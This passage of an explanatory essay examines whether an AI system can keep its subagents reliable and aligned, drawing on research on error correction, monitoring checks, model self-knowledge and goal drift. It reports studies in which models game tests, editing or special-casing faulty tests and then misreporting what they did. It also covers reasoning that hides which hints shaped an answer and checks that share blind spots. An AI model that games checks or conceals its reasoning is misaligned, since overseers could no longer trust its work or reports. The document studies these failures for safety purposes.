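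A critic in the same discussion proposed that an aligned AI could design a successor with error-correcting codes so good that its copies would practically never become corrupted. The defender replied that error correction at one level reveals little about errors at the next, where it is also less clear what counts as an error. This seems right. A checksum, a short number calculated from a file, can confirm that a negotiator's code hasn't changed, but it can't show whether the negotiator's tactics still serve the company. The data-rate theorem assumes that the controller knows what zero error means. For high-level goals, a parent may have plenty of information and still not know how to interpret it. This lack of understanding is a real difficulty, but the limits on how much information a system can handle don't show that it is permanent.

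### Copying errors and selection

The data-rate theorem covers errors that grow within a subagent. Errors can also spread when subagents copy one another. The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out in 1971 how accurate copying must be for selection to preserve a favoured sequence of molecules. If the sequence has L parts, each part has a probability u of changing when copied, and an unchanged sequence leaves σ times as many copies as the average variant, the sequence survives only if

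σ × (1 − u)ᴸ > 1

Suppose a negotiator's instructions have 1,000 elements, and the parent copies correct versions twice as often as altered ones. If each element has a 1 in 2,000 chance of changing with each copy, correct versions persist but make up only about 21 per cent of the population. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, they disappear, even though the parent still copies them twice as often. This sharp change is called the *error threshold*.

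Living things with longer genomes generally copy them more accurately. Many RNA viruses have around 10,000 letters of genetic code and miscopy roughly one letter in every 10,000 to one million. Human cells have billions of letters, and use proofreading and repair to lower the error rate to roughly one in a billion or less.

A parent system that copies files can do much better still, because a checksum will catch almost any accidental change. Copying becomes a problem only if altered subagents can pass on their changes without going through the parent, as with the notes in the shared folder. Landry and Ellen expect altered parts to out-reproduce the originals, which would make σ less than 1, and then even perfect copying wouldn't save the originals. But if the parent starts every subagent from a verified master copy and clears the folder each night, altered versions leave no descendants, however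 well they would otherwise have spread. Correcting errors gets harder if the parent trains new subagents on what old ones have done, because it may then write the old ones' errors into the master copy.

### Reliable systems from unreliable parts

In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956), the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could work reliably if every part sometimes failed. If a yes-or-no signal passes through 1,000 components in a row, and each reverses it 1 per cent of the time, the final signal is about as likely to be wrong as right.

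Now suppose that at each stage, a component takes a majority vote of three independent copies of the signal, and this component also errs 1 per cent of the time. If the probability that each copy is wrong is x, the probability that the result is wrong is

0.01 + 0.98 × (3x² − 2x³)

The error rate settles at about 1.03 per cent and stays there however many stages follow. The method stops working only when the voting components fail more than one time in six. Small errors therefore don't have to compound, even when the parts that correct them are as unreliable as the rest, so not every monitor needs a monitor of its own.

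Error correction requires redundancy, though, and many AI systems have none. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) points out that several components do the same job in von Neumann's circuits, whereas an AI agent usually divides a task among subagents that do different jobs. If a project has 1,000 parts that all have to be right, and each is right 99.9 per cent of the time, the whole project is right only 37 per cent of the time.

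Checks can provide some of the missing protection. The purchasing system takes 100,000 consequential steps a day. If one step in 100,000 is a harmful deviation, the system will average one a day. If a check catches 99 per cent of deviations before they take effect, one will get through every 100 days on average. A second, equally good check that fails independently of the first would reduce this to one every 10,000 days, or about 27 years.

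The low failure rate depends on that independence. Suppose each check still misses 1 per cent of deviations, but half of the misses come from a blind spot they share, perhaps because both use the same language model. One deviation then gets through about every 199 days instead of every 27 years. Ten more checks with the same blind spot would make almost no difference. Adding one check of a completely different kind, such as comparing invoices with what has arrived at the warehouse, would help more.

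Subagents can also cause one another to fail. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes experiments that planted an error in one agent's instructions and measured how many others adopted it. The error spreads like an epidemic. If each agent that adopts it passes it to 0.8 others on average, it reaches about five agents in all and dies out, but at 1.5 it can spread through most of the system. Repeated exposure increases the spread, because an agent is more likely to accept a false claim it receives from several other agents.

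Better models may not help with this. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that groups of large models reached almost total consensus and corrected very few errors, while small models stayed more independent. It suggests that capable models give more persuasive reasons for their mistakes, so other models defer to them. A parent that wants independent opinions should therefore collect them before its subagents talk to one another.

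### Whether larger bodies get more cancer

Supporters of substrate needs convergence use cancer to show how a system can lose control of its parts. In the 1970s, the epidemiologist Richard Peto noticed that people don't have a vastly greater risk of cancer than mice, even though a person has about 1,000 times as many cells and lives about 30 times as long. Biologists call this *Peto's paradox*. If more parts always made control harder, large animals should get far more cancer than small ones.

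Researchers no longer agree on Peto's paradox, the observation that larger species do not get more cancer despite having more cells. *Cancer Risk Across Mammals* (Vincze et al., 2022) used zoo records for 191 species and found that the risk of dying from cancer was largely unrelated to body mass. But *Cancer Prevalence across Vertebrates* (Compton et al., 2025) examined 16,049 post-mortem records from 292 species and found that larger animals had more cancer, although for malignant tumours the pattern appeared only after adjusting for length of pregnancy. *No Evidence for Peto's Paradox in Terrestrial Vertebrates* (Butler et al., 2025) analysed 263 species and also found no support for the paradox.

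Researchers disagree about whether larger species get more cancer at all, but nobody has found that cancer rises in proportion to the number of cells. An Asian elephant weighs over 100,000 times as much as a mouse, so if each of its cells carried the same risk as a mouse's, no elephant would live long enough to breed. A 2015 study estimated that about 5 per cent of elephants die of cancer, compared with 11 to 25 per cent of people. Elephants have about 20 copies of TP53, a gene that helps stop damaged cells from multiplying, whereas people have one. Butler and colleagues also found signs that birds and mammals whose ancestors grew large quickly had evolved better defences.

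These findings suggest that better defences can roughly keep up with a growing number of parts. They give less reason to expect perfect control, since cancer occurs in almost every species that biologists have examined closely. Animals' defences also evolved over many generations, in which the animals with poor defences died. A single AI couldn't learn from its own destruction, although it could test its defences on smaller systems first.

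### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tried von Neumann's approach with language models on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. A model that made a mistake on 1 per cent of moves would typically fail after about 100 moves.

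Instead of asking one agent to solve the whole puzzle, Meyerson and colleagues gave each agent a single move. Each saw only the current position, the previous move and a general strategy. Several agents answered the same question independently, and an answer won when it was k votes ahead of every other answer. If each agent is right with probability p and there is only one plausible wrong answer, the probability that the right answer wins is

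1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p at 99 per cent and k at 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a million moves, so the chance of finishing the puzzle without a mistake is roughly one in three. Raising k to 4 makes that chance about 99 per cent. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task 1,000 times as long would need a lead one or two votes larger.

Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small and fairly cheap model, with k set to 3, and the system made every move correctly. They discarded any answer from the model that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (short pieces of text), since these were signs that its reasoning had gone wrong. In the full run, discarding these answers helped mainly by reducing the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Even so, some moves were unusually difficult for no obvious reason, and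 one took 18 rounds of voting.

The experiment refutes the idea that small errors must build up over a long task, but it was an easy case for error correction. The agents already had the strategy, which specified one correct move for each position. A negotiator may have several reasonable replies to an offer, and voting cannot determine which will turn out best. Voting also makes errors more likely when most agents share a mistake. If agents choose the right answer 40 per cent of the time and the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, voting until one answer leads by three selects the right one only about 23 per cent of the time.

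Meyerson and colleagues also suggest that agents with tiny tasks and little information would be easier to confine and audit, and would find it harder to collude. They leave open how many important tasks people or AIs can divide up this finely. In their model, the computation needed for reliable voting grows exponentially with the number of steps each agent handles. A parent that had several subagents each run a long negotiation and then vote on the results would therefore need much more computation to get the same protection.

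### How the arrangement of agents affects errors

Most teams of AI agents divide their work much less finely. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research and software repair. The study tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, and gave teams and single agents the same total computing budget.

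| Arrangement | How the agents work together | Tasks solved | Trace-level error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent | Agents work separately, and a final step joins their answers without checking them | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | Agents debate one another's answers | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Centralised | A coordinator assigns the work and checks the results | 46.3% | 4.4 |
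| Hybrid | A coordinator checks the results, and agents can also exchange messages | 45.2% | 5.1 |

The figure of 17.2 is a trace-level factor, which Kim and colleagues define as a measure of the extra computation that coordination failures cause, not of how many more wrong answers independent teams gave. Independent teams failed on 63 per cent of tasks, about 1.2 times as often as single agents, which failed on 53.4 per cent. When Kim and colleagues took other features of the teams into account, the error factor had no significant effect of its own on performance.

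*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves that a team of n unchecked agents can fail at most n times as often as one agent, and treats the figures of 17.2 and 4.4 as broadly consistent with its theory. But the teams in the main comparison had at most four agents, so by that theorem 17.2 can't be a ratio of failure rates. The results do support the weaker claim that checking helps. Teams in which agents or a coordinator checked the work made 22.7 per cent fewer factual errors on average than single agents, while independent teams made 4.6 per cent more.

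The task mattered much more than how the agents were arranged. Centralised teams raised the success rate in financial analysis from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent, because different agents could research different parts of a company at once. In a planning task based on the game Minecraft, they lowered it from 56.8 to 28.2 per cent. Each step in that task depended on the one before, and the agents used up their budget telling one another things they could all see. Overall, teams did about as well as single agents.

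More capable models have appeared since, so the success rates are out of date, but agents may still need as many exchanges to coordinate. The number of exchanges grew faster than the number of agents, and Kim and colleagues estimate that ten agents would need about 157, compared with seven for an agent working alone. They tested no more than nine agents, so we can't predict from their results how 1,000 would behave. The results do suggest that the purchasing system should give most of its negotiators separate jobs and have them report to a checker instead of to one another.

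### Random failures and consistent ones

Voting and averaging remove random errors, but not errors that every subagent makes in the same direction. It therefore matters which kind AI systems tend to make. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by giving models the same question many times, usually at least 30, and dividing their error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

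*Bias* is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and *variance* is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. A model that consistently pursued the wrong goal would have high bias, while a "hot mess" that failed in a different way each time would have high variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*.

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. This held even when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. In larger Qwen3 models, the share of errors from variance was smaller on easy questions but tended to be larger on the hardest ones, although that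 second trend was noisy.

In an experiment closely related to mesa-optimizers, Hägele and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance. The networks seemed to learn what the goal was sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps.

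A model can become more reliable even as its incoherence rises. Suppose one model has a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 6, and a second has 1 and 2. The second makes less than a third as much error, but its incoherence is 67 per cent, up from 60. Hägele and colleagues also needed tasks with known right answers, and they believe the training goals for these tasks were sound. They expect bias to dominate as models improve if developers reward the wrong thing. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether subagents will acquire goals that nobody intended.

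A parent system can correct random errors more easily than bias. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. For the first model above, averaging six answers would reduce the variance from 6 to 1 but leave the bias term at 4. The parent can do this only before anyone acts on an answer, because an action such as a payment can't be repeated and averaged. It can ask six subagents what they would pay, compare their answers, and then release one payment.

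## How well current models predict their own behaviour

Averaging several answers doesn't remove an error that they all share, so a parent system needs to know in advance how its subagents tend to go wrong. If they run on the same language model as the parent, the parent could predict their behaviour by predicting what it would do in their place. Researchers have tested how accurate such predictions are.

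### Itself, a copy or a component

A model predicts *itself*, in the strict sense, when it reports what it is computing or about to do in the same run. It predicts a *copy* when it forecasts what the same network would do in another conversation, with different instructions and information. It predicts a *component* when it forecasts what part of its own network will do.

Success at one of these tasks doesn't guarantee success at the others. A person may know they are angry now but misjudge how they will behave in a meeting next month and have no idea how their brain recognises a face. The purchasing system would mostly need to predict copies, such as a negotiator that runs on the parent's own model in another context, and components, such as a mesa-optimizer that formed inside the parent's network.

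Most experiments on "self-prediction" test the prediction of copies, because researchers ask the question in one conversation and observe the behaviour in another.

### Training a model to predict its own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models questions about how they would answer a given prompt, such as what the second character of the answer would be or whether they would choose the option that brought them more wealth. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

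At first, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model further (fine-tuned it) on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. GPT-4o's accuracy on new sets of questions rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent.

To test whether this reflected self-knowledge, Binder and colleagues trained other models on the same examples. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly only 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4 per cent of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's 36.6 per cent of the time. When the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its self-predictions partly changed to match, agreeing with its new behaviour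 in 35.4 per cent of cases and its old behaviour in 21.7 per cent.

The advantage disappeared on harder questions. Models couldn't beat simple guessing when they had to predict the length of a long answer, the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of a story's main character. They could predict fairly well whether they would give in to pressure such as "Are you sure?", but self-knowledge didn't help. Llama was right about itself 74.5 per cent of the time, slightly less often than GPT-4o was right about Llama (76.5 per cent).

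Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts its own behaviour by *self-simulation*, in which it works out its answer internally and then reports the property it was asked about. This would explain the failures, since a model can't work out a whole film review before it writes the first word. It would also limit the method's value to a parent system, because a negotiation takes many messages. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that, for short answers, one could simply run the model and check its output.

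### Self-knowledge or similarity

A model might also predict itself well only because no other model is as similar to it. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested this on 21 open models of 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, without fine-tuning. They measured the probability each model gave to a grammatical sentence and to an ungrammatical version of it, then asked the model questions such as which sentence was better English. They ran a similar test on choosing the next word in a text.

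The models usually answered the grammar questions correctly, but their answers correlated only weakly with their own probabilities. The correlation never exceeded 0.25, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched the probabilities of a nearly identical model, such as one that differed only in the random numbers at the start of training.

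Song and colleagues think Binder's team may have found an advantage in self-prediction because it trained models to predict themselves and didn't fully control for similarity between models. They accept that larger, closed models might do better. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, takes a middle position in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). He thinks models predict themselves better than they predict other models because they can access the concepts they have learned, but he doesn't think this shows that they are aware of their own processing.

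If similarity explains the advantage, a parent could predict an exact copy about as well as it predicts itself. The advantage would shrink as further training changed the copy, and it would be small when the parent predicts a component that works differently from the whole.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, propose a stricter test, under which a system introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. They compare a model that infers its state from its own output to a patient who checks for a fever by reading a thermometer, which anyone else in the room could also read.

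Their experiment tested self-prediction in the strict sense. Four models from OpenAI and Google each wrote a sentence and then judged whether their *temperature*, a setting that controls how random their word choices are, was high or low. They almost always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the real setting. They were no more accurate than other models that read the same sentences. Temperature is an especially hard case, though, because software applies it to the network's output and the network never receives it as an input.

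### Describing tendencies learned in training

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of a tendency, such as taking risks or writing insecure code, without describing the tendency. The models could then describe it themselves, in statements such as "The code I write is insecure". A parent that had just trained a negotiator could use this ability to find out what the negotiator had learned. But Song, Mahowald and Hu suggest another explanation, that the models had already been trained on text in which people who write such code describe it as insecure.

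*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using random preferences. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on choices made by 100 imaginary people. Macbeth, for example, always chose between flats that differed in five features, such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers gave each feature a random weight between −100 and 100, so the models couldn't guess from common sense whether Macbeth liked high ceilings. The models saw 50 of his choices but never the weights.

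After training, Plunkett and colleagues used new choices to work out the weights each model was using. In separate conversations, they asked the models to report those weights. Reported and actual weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. For the original versions, which hadn't learned the preferences, the correlations between their reports and the same weights were only 0.10 and −0.01.

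Training the models on correct reports for half of the people raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also improved their reports about preferences that the researchers hadn't given them. Even so, with a correlation of 0.74, the reports account for only about 55 per cent of the variation in the actual weights.

The experiment still tests how well a model describes a copy of itself in another conversation. But it comes closer than Binder's to testing descriptions of something inside the network, because the model has to report what drives a choice rather than just predict it. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect. Training may have stored a description of each preference along with the preference itself. The models were also given a list of five things to weigh, so they didn't have to identify the factors themselves. A parent that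 asked a negotiator only about price, quality and delivery dates could miss a goal that wasn't on the list.

### Noticing a change inside the network

Lindsey tested whether a model could detect a change in its current state. He added a pattern of activity representing a concept to the network, then asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 could often detect the change and name the concept. It also tested six open models with 1 to 26 billion parameters. Models with 1 billion parameters did no better than chance, but the ability appeared reliably at 2 to 3 billion and generally improved with size.

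The results depend heavily on the concept. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), Gemma-3-12B correctly identified the position of an injected concept in 84 per cent of cases for one set of concepts and 18 per cent for another. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 48 and 2 per cent.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) questions what the models are detecting. In Lindsey's design, altering a network's activity always made its state unusual, so a model could succeed just by noticing that something was odd. Singh and colleagues added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported that their internal activity had been changed in these trials, even when they were told to distinguish such changes from the effects of the prompt. The researchers couldn't test the version of Claude that Lindsey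 used because nobody outside Anthropic has access to it.

They also examined experiments in which a model learns from examples to predict a label that researchers have computed from its internal activity. Simple classifiers that saw only the input text did at least as well as the models. When the researchers made the labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the most common label. The models had probably been predicting the labels from the text rather than from their own internal activity.

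A parent system could use an alarm even if the alarm didn't count as introspection. If a supplier's email and a fault in the network both set it off, the parent could investigate each time. But such an alarm indicates a present state, and planting a concept is a much simpler event than the growth of a component with its own goal. The experiments don't show that a model could notice such a component or forecast what it would do.

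### What a network can put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) suggests one reason why self-reports might miss so much. It starts from the fact that people have access to only a small part of what their brains do. For example, someone can describe a plan to go shopping but not the processing that keeps them upright (*A global workspace in language models*, Anthropic's 2026 summary of the study).

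Gurnee and colleagues built a tool called the Jacobian lens, which measures how each pattern of activity in a network tends to affect what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens identifies the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. The researchers call these representations the *J-space*. They argue that a model can report what is in the J-space and reason with it flexibly, while most of the model's other processing is automatic and inaccessible. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the J-space occupies a band of the network's intermediate layers.

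If this is right, a parent could answer every question about itself honestly and still leave out a component's goal, because the component's processing might never enter the J-space. The parent would then have to examine its own network with instruments, as it would another system's. Even when the parent can report something, the report may be inaccurate.

Written reasoning has similar gaps. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) judges the evidence for privileged access to be mixed. It describes experiments in which researchers hid hints about the answer in a prompt. The models used the hints, but their reasoning acknowledged them in only a minority of cases. A parent that read a negotiator's reasoning might therefore miss what had persuaded it.

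### Forecasting success before an attempt

A parent also has to decide which jobs a subagent can do. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues asked models to estimate, before answering a factual question, how likely they were to get it right. According to Binder and colleagues, several studies found that models trained to make such estimates stayed reasonably well calibrated on new kinds of question. A well-calibrated model gets, for example, about 80 per cent of questions right when it gives itself an 80 per cent chance. Kadavath's team also compared models' forecasts about themselves with forecasts by other models. The results were mixed but generally favoured self-knowledge. The models tested were only about as capable as GPT-3.

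In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran nine behavioural tests on nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and tested those three with and without reasoning. One test asked models to predict how well they would score in different academic subjects. When they had only a description of the test, the correlation between their forecasts and their real scores was 0.06. It rose to 0.43 when they saw the exact questions, but their forecasts for "capable AI agents in general" matched their own scores almost as well, with a correlation of 0.40.

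The average of other models' real scores was a much better predictor than either, with a correlation of 0.83. Models mostly do badly on the same subjects, so self-knowledge could add little. A parent that keeps good records can therefore estimate a new subagent's chances of success from how similar ones have done. But scores on exam questions may be a poor guide to whether a negotiator will complete a contract that takes weeks.

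### Foreseeing misbehaviour

Models differ more in how they behave than in which subjects they find hard, so self-knowledge could be more useful for predicting behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar's other tests covered behaviour such as lying under pressure, breaking a company's rules and abandoning a correct answer when a user objects. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual behaviour across all nine tests.

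| What the models saw | Asked about themselves | Asked about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

With the exact questions, a model's answers about itself fitted its own behaviour (0.27) only slightly better than they fitted other models' behaviour (0.25). The answers contained a little information that other models' behaviour didn't provide. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a general theory of how AI assistants behave but little knowledge of their own tendencies.

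Models also gave more flattering answers when asked about themselves. On tests of harmful behaviour, models given only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer under pressure, whatever the subject. A parent trying to predict how its copies might misbehave would do better to ask what a typical AI would do.

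*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) compared what seven models said about shortcuts with what they did. Each model faced 200 dilemmas in which it could choose an honest option or a shortcut, such as marking a failing software test as skipped. It then attempted 20 small programming tasks under six conditions, for a total of 120 attempts. Every task came with five tests, one of which contradicted the written specification, so a correct program couldn't pass them all. Editing the tests or writing a program to pass the faulty one counted as cheating.

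| Model | Shortcuts chosen in 200 dilemmas | Attempts with cheating, out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 103 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 83 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 2 | 120 |

The other two models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus, chose 63 shortcuts between them, nearly all after the researchers asked them to imagine having human impulses. They cheated in 78 and 83 attempts respectively. Four models gave the same answers to the dilemmas but then behaved very differently, so a parent couldn't have used those answers to decide which of the four to trust.

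The dilemmas didn't require a forecast, however, and they made clear which option was the shortcut. In the programming tasks, the model was told to follow the specification but also learned that its work would be accepted only if every test passed. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence that gave the specification priority and asked the model to report any conflict, none of the seven models cheated in 280 attempts. Some of what looked like poor self-knowledge may therefore have been uncertainty about which instruction mattered more. A parent that can remove this uncertainty has less need to forecast how a subagent will resolve it.

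In 97 per cent of the attempts where models cheated, they recognised in their reasoning that the test conflicted with the specification, but they explained the conflict clearly in only 30 per cent of the final reports. Kimi K3 wrote about half of those clear reports.

A parent may get an earlier warning from a subagent's internal activity. *Breaking Bad* (2026) studied Qwen3.6-27B on similar impossible programming tasks and found a pattern of activity that represents a task going badly. On average, this pattern began to separate runs that ended in cheating from honest failures about five turns before the cheating. When the researchers moderately suppressed the pattern, the model kept trying honest solutions for longer. Stronger suppression stopped the cheating, but only because the model no longer recognised that it was failing.

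Of these experiments, this one comes closest to predicting a component, but an outside observer makes the prediction, not the model itself. An average difference between runs also doesn't mean that a parent could reliably forecast each run.

### Whether a more capable system would do better

The evidence on scale differs by task. Larger models are generally better at detecting a planted concept, but Blandfort and Pawar found that frontier models were not clearly better than smaller ones at describing their own behaviour across situations. On the four tests that allowed a comparison, the correlation for frontier models was only 0.02 higher, with enough uncertainty to allow for a modest gain or loss. Frontier models did seem better at predicting AI assistants in general, which might be enough for a parent whose subagents were typical assistants.

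Blandfort and Pawar suggest why scale may not help. A model computes its answer to a single prompt in one pass through the network, so it may be able to learn to report that answer. But no single pass represents how often the model gives in to pressure across hundreds of situations. A much more capable system might overcome this by simulating many situations before it answered, but the simulations would take extra compute.

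Training could help too, but it changes the behaviour the model has to predict. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour, the models got better at predicting the recorded behaviour, but their actual behaviour changed. Their predictions then partly described how they had behaved before fine-tuning, and the improvement didn't carry over widely to other tests.

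A parent could avoid that difficulty by training a separate forecaster and leaving the negotiator as it was. The separate forecaster might be just as accurate. When Blandfort and Pawar gave models a record of their own past behaviour, the models' predictions reached a correlation of 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, reached 0.28 using the same records.

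## Whether goals survive delegation in current systems

When a parent agent can predict its subagents only roughly, it relies more on giving them the right goal and on their keeping it. Developers have some experience with this because in many AI products, one language model now delegates work to others. The goals are modest, such as answering a research question, but agents still lose track of them fairly often.

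### How an orchestrator hands over a task

An *orchestrator* is an agent that divides a job, gives the pieces to subagents and combines their results. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes one that researches questions for users. A lead agent plans the research and starts several subagents, typically three to five at a time. Each has its own instructions and *context window*, the text that a model can take into account at once. A subagent searches, judges what it has found, searches again and returns a condensed answer. The lead agent then starts more subagents or ends the research.

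In the 2025 system, the lead agent couldn't steer its subagents while they worked and had to wait for a whole group to finish. The results therefore depended heavily on the opening instruction, which was often too short in early versions. When the lead agent asked only for research on the semiconductor shortage, one subagent explored the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The instruction allowed all these readings, so none of the subagents had disobeyed it. Anthropic concluded that each subagent needs an objective, an answer format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits on its task. These are pointers to a larger goal, in Demski and Garrabrant's sense, and the lead agent has to work out what to put in them.

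An agent can also lose a goal it once had. Anthropic's system truncates the lead agent's context once it passes 200,000 tokens, so the lead agent saves its plan in a separate memory before it starts. Without that copy, it could finish a long investigation with its findings but no record of the plan behind them.

Summaries are another weak point. Anthropic compares them to the game of telephone, in which a message changes as people pass it on. It recommends that subagents save reports and code as files and send the lead agent references to those files instead of their full contents.

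Instructions passed down to subagents can degrade in the same way. Suppose a purchase has 20 conditions, and each has a 2 per cent chance of being dropped each time one agent restates the task for another. All 20 will survive one handover about 67 per cent of the time, but three handovers only about 30 per cent of the time. A parent agent can avoid much of this loss by attaching the original order to every restatement, but each subagent then has more to read and may see information it doesn't need.

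Delegation still improved performance. A team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents led by Claude Opus 4 did 90.2 per cent better than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal research test. Much of the gain came from using more tokens on each question. Such teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, compared with about four times as many for single agents. Anthropic also found that small changes to the lead agent could alter its subagents' behaviour unpredictably, which suggests that a parent agent may have trouble predicting the effects of its own instructions.

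### How often teams lose the task

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines 1,642 records of teams of LLM agents at work, from seven software frameworks. The teams failed between 41 and 86.7 per cent of the time, depending on the framework. The paper sorts the failures into 14 kinds in three groups. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which uses the same taxonomy, lists the share of each group.

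| Group | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the system | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task specification (11.8%), losing the conversation's history (2.8%), disobeying the assigned role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Wandering from the task (7.4%), failing to ask for clarification (6.8%) |
| Checking the work | 23.5% | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

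In about 30 per cent of these failures (the sum of five entries in the table), an agent ignored its task or role, wandered from the task, forgot what had happened or guessed at an unclear instruction. Many of the others, such as repeating steps, show a lack of competence that would harm any project. "Misalignment" here mostly means poor coordination, and nothing in the taxonomy suggests that the agents had acquired goals of their own.

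The models were from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation, so the failure rates are out of date. The share of each type of failure may have changed too, since better models probably repeat themselves less. But a more capable subagent still can't know which semiconductor shortage the parent meant unless it asks.

### Keeping a goal under pressure

A subagent that has understood its goal may still drift from it over a long task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues tested this in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) by putting language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of the context, gave each agent a goal such as maximising profit. Messages during the simulation then pushed it towards a competing goal such as cutting emissions.

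All the agents drifted somewhat, but they drifted less when the prompt stated emphatically that profit was their only goal. In another version, the agents had to pursue one goal for a time as a means to the other, and the longer they did so, the worse they were at returning to the original goal. Delegated tasks often have a similar structure. For example, if the parent tells a negotiator to build good relations with a supplier for three months and then bargain hard, the negotiator may never start bargaining.

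Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models and measured drift at each step as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (A − M) / T

A is the money invested in shares that serve the assigned goal, M is the money in shares that serve the competing goal, and T is the total budget. Drift runs from 0 for perfect adherence to 1 for complete drift. A fund with $80,000 of its $100,000 in the first kind of share and the rest in the second has a drift of 0.2.

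GPT-4o-mini drifted over 30 steps of pressure, but GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed only small fluctuations. Developers seem to have largely solved the problem in its original form, at least for a choice this simple.

### Drift inherited from another agent

The newer models did much worse when they took over from an agent that had already drifted. Menon and colleagues gave them the record of a 30-step run by GPT-4o-mini and let them continue for ten steps, with the same system prompt and pressure. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash usually drifted further from the goal. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before answering generally identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently recovered.

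A longer test combined this with a change of goal. The instructions told the agent to minimise emissions for 32 steps and then switch to profit. GPT-4o-mini managed the fund for those 32 steps and ten more, and then another model took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reduced its drift to zero within ten steps. Most of the others recognised the new goal and put new money into profitable shares, but didn't sell the environmental shares they had inherited. Similarly, a new negotiator might follow the company's current policy on every contract it signs but leave its predecessor's bad contracts in force.

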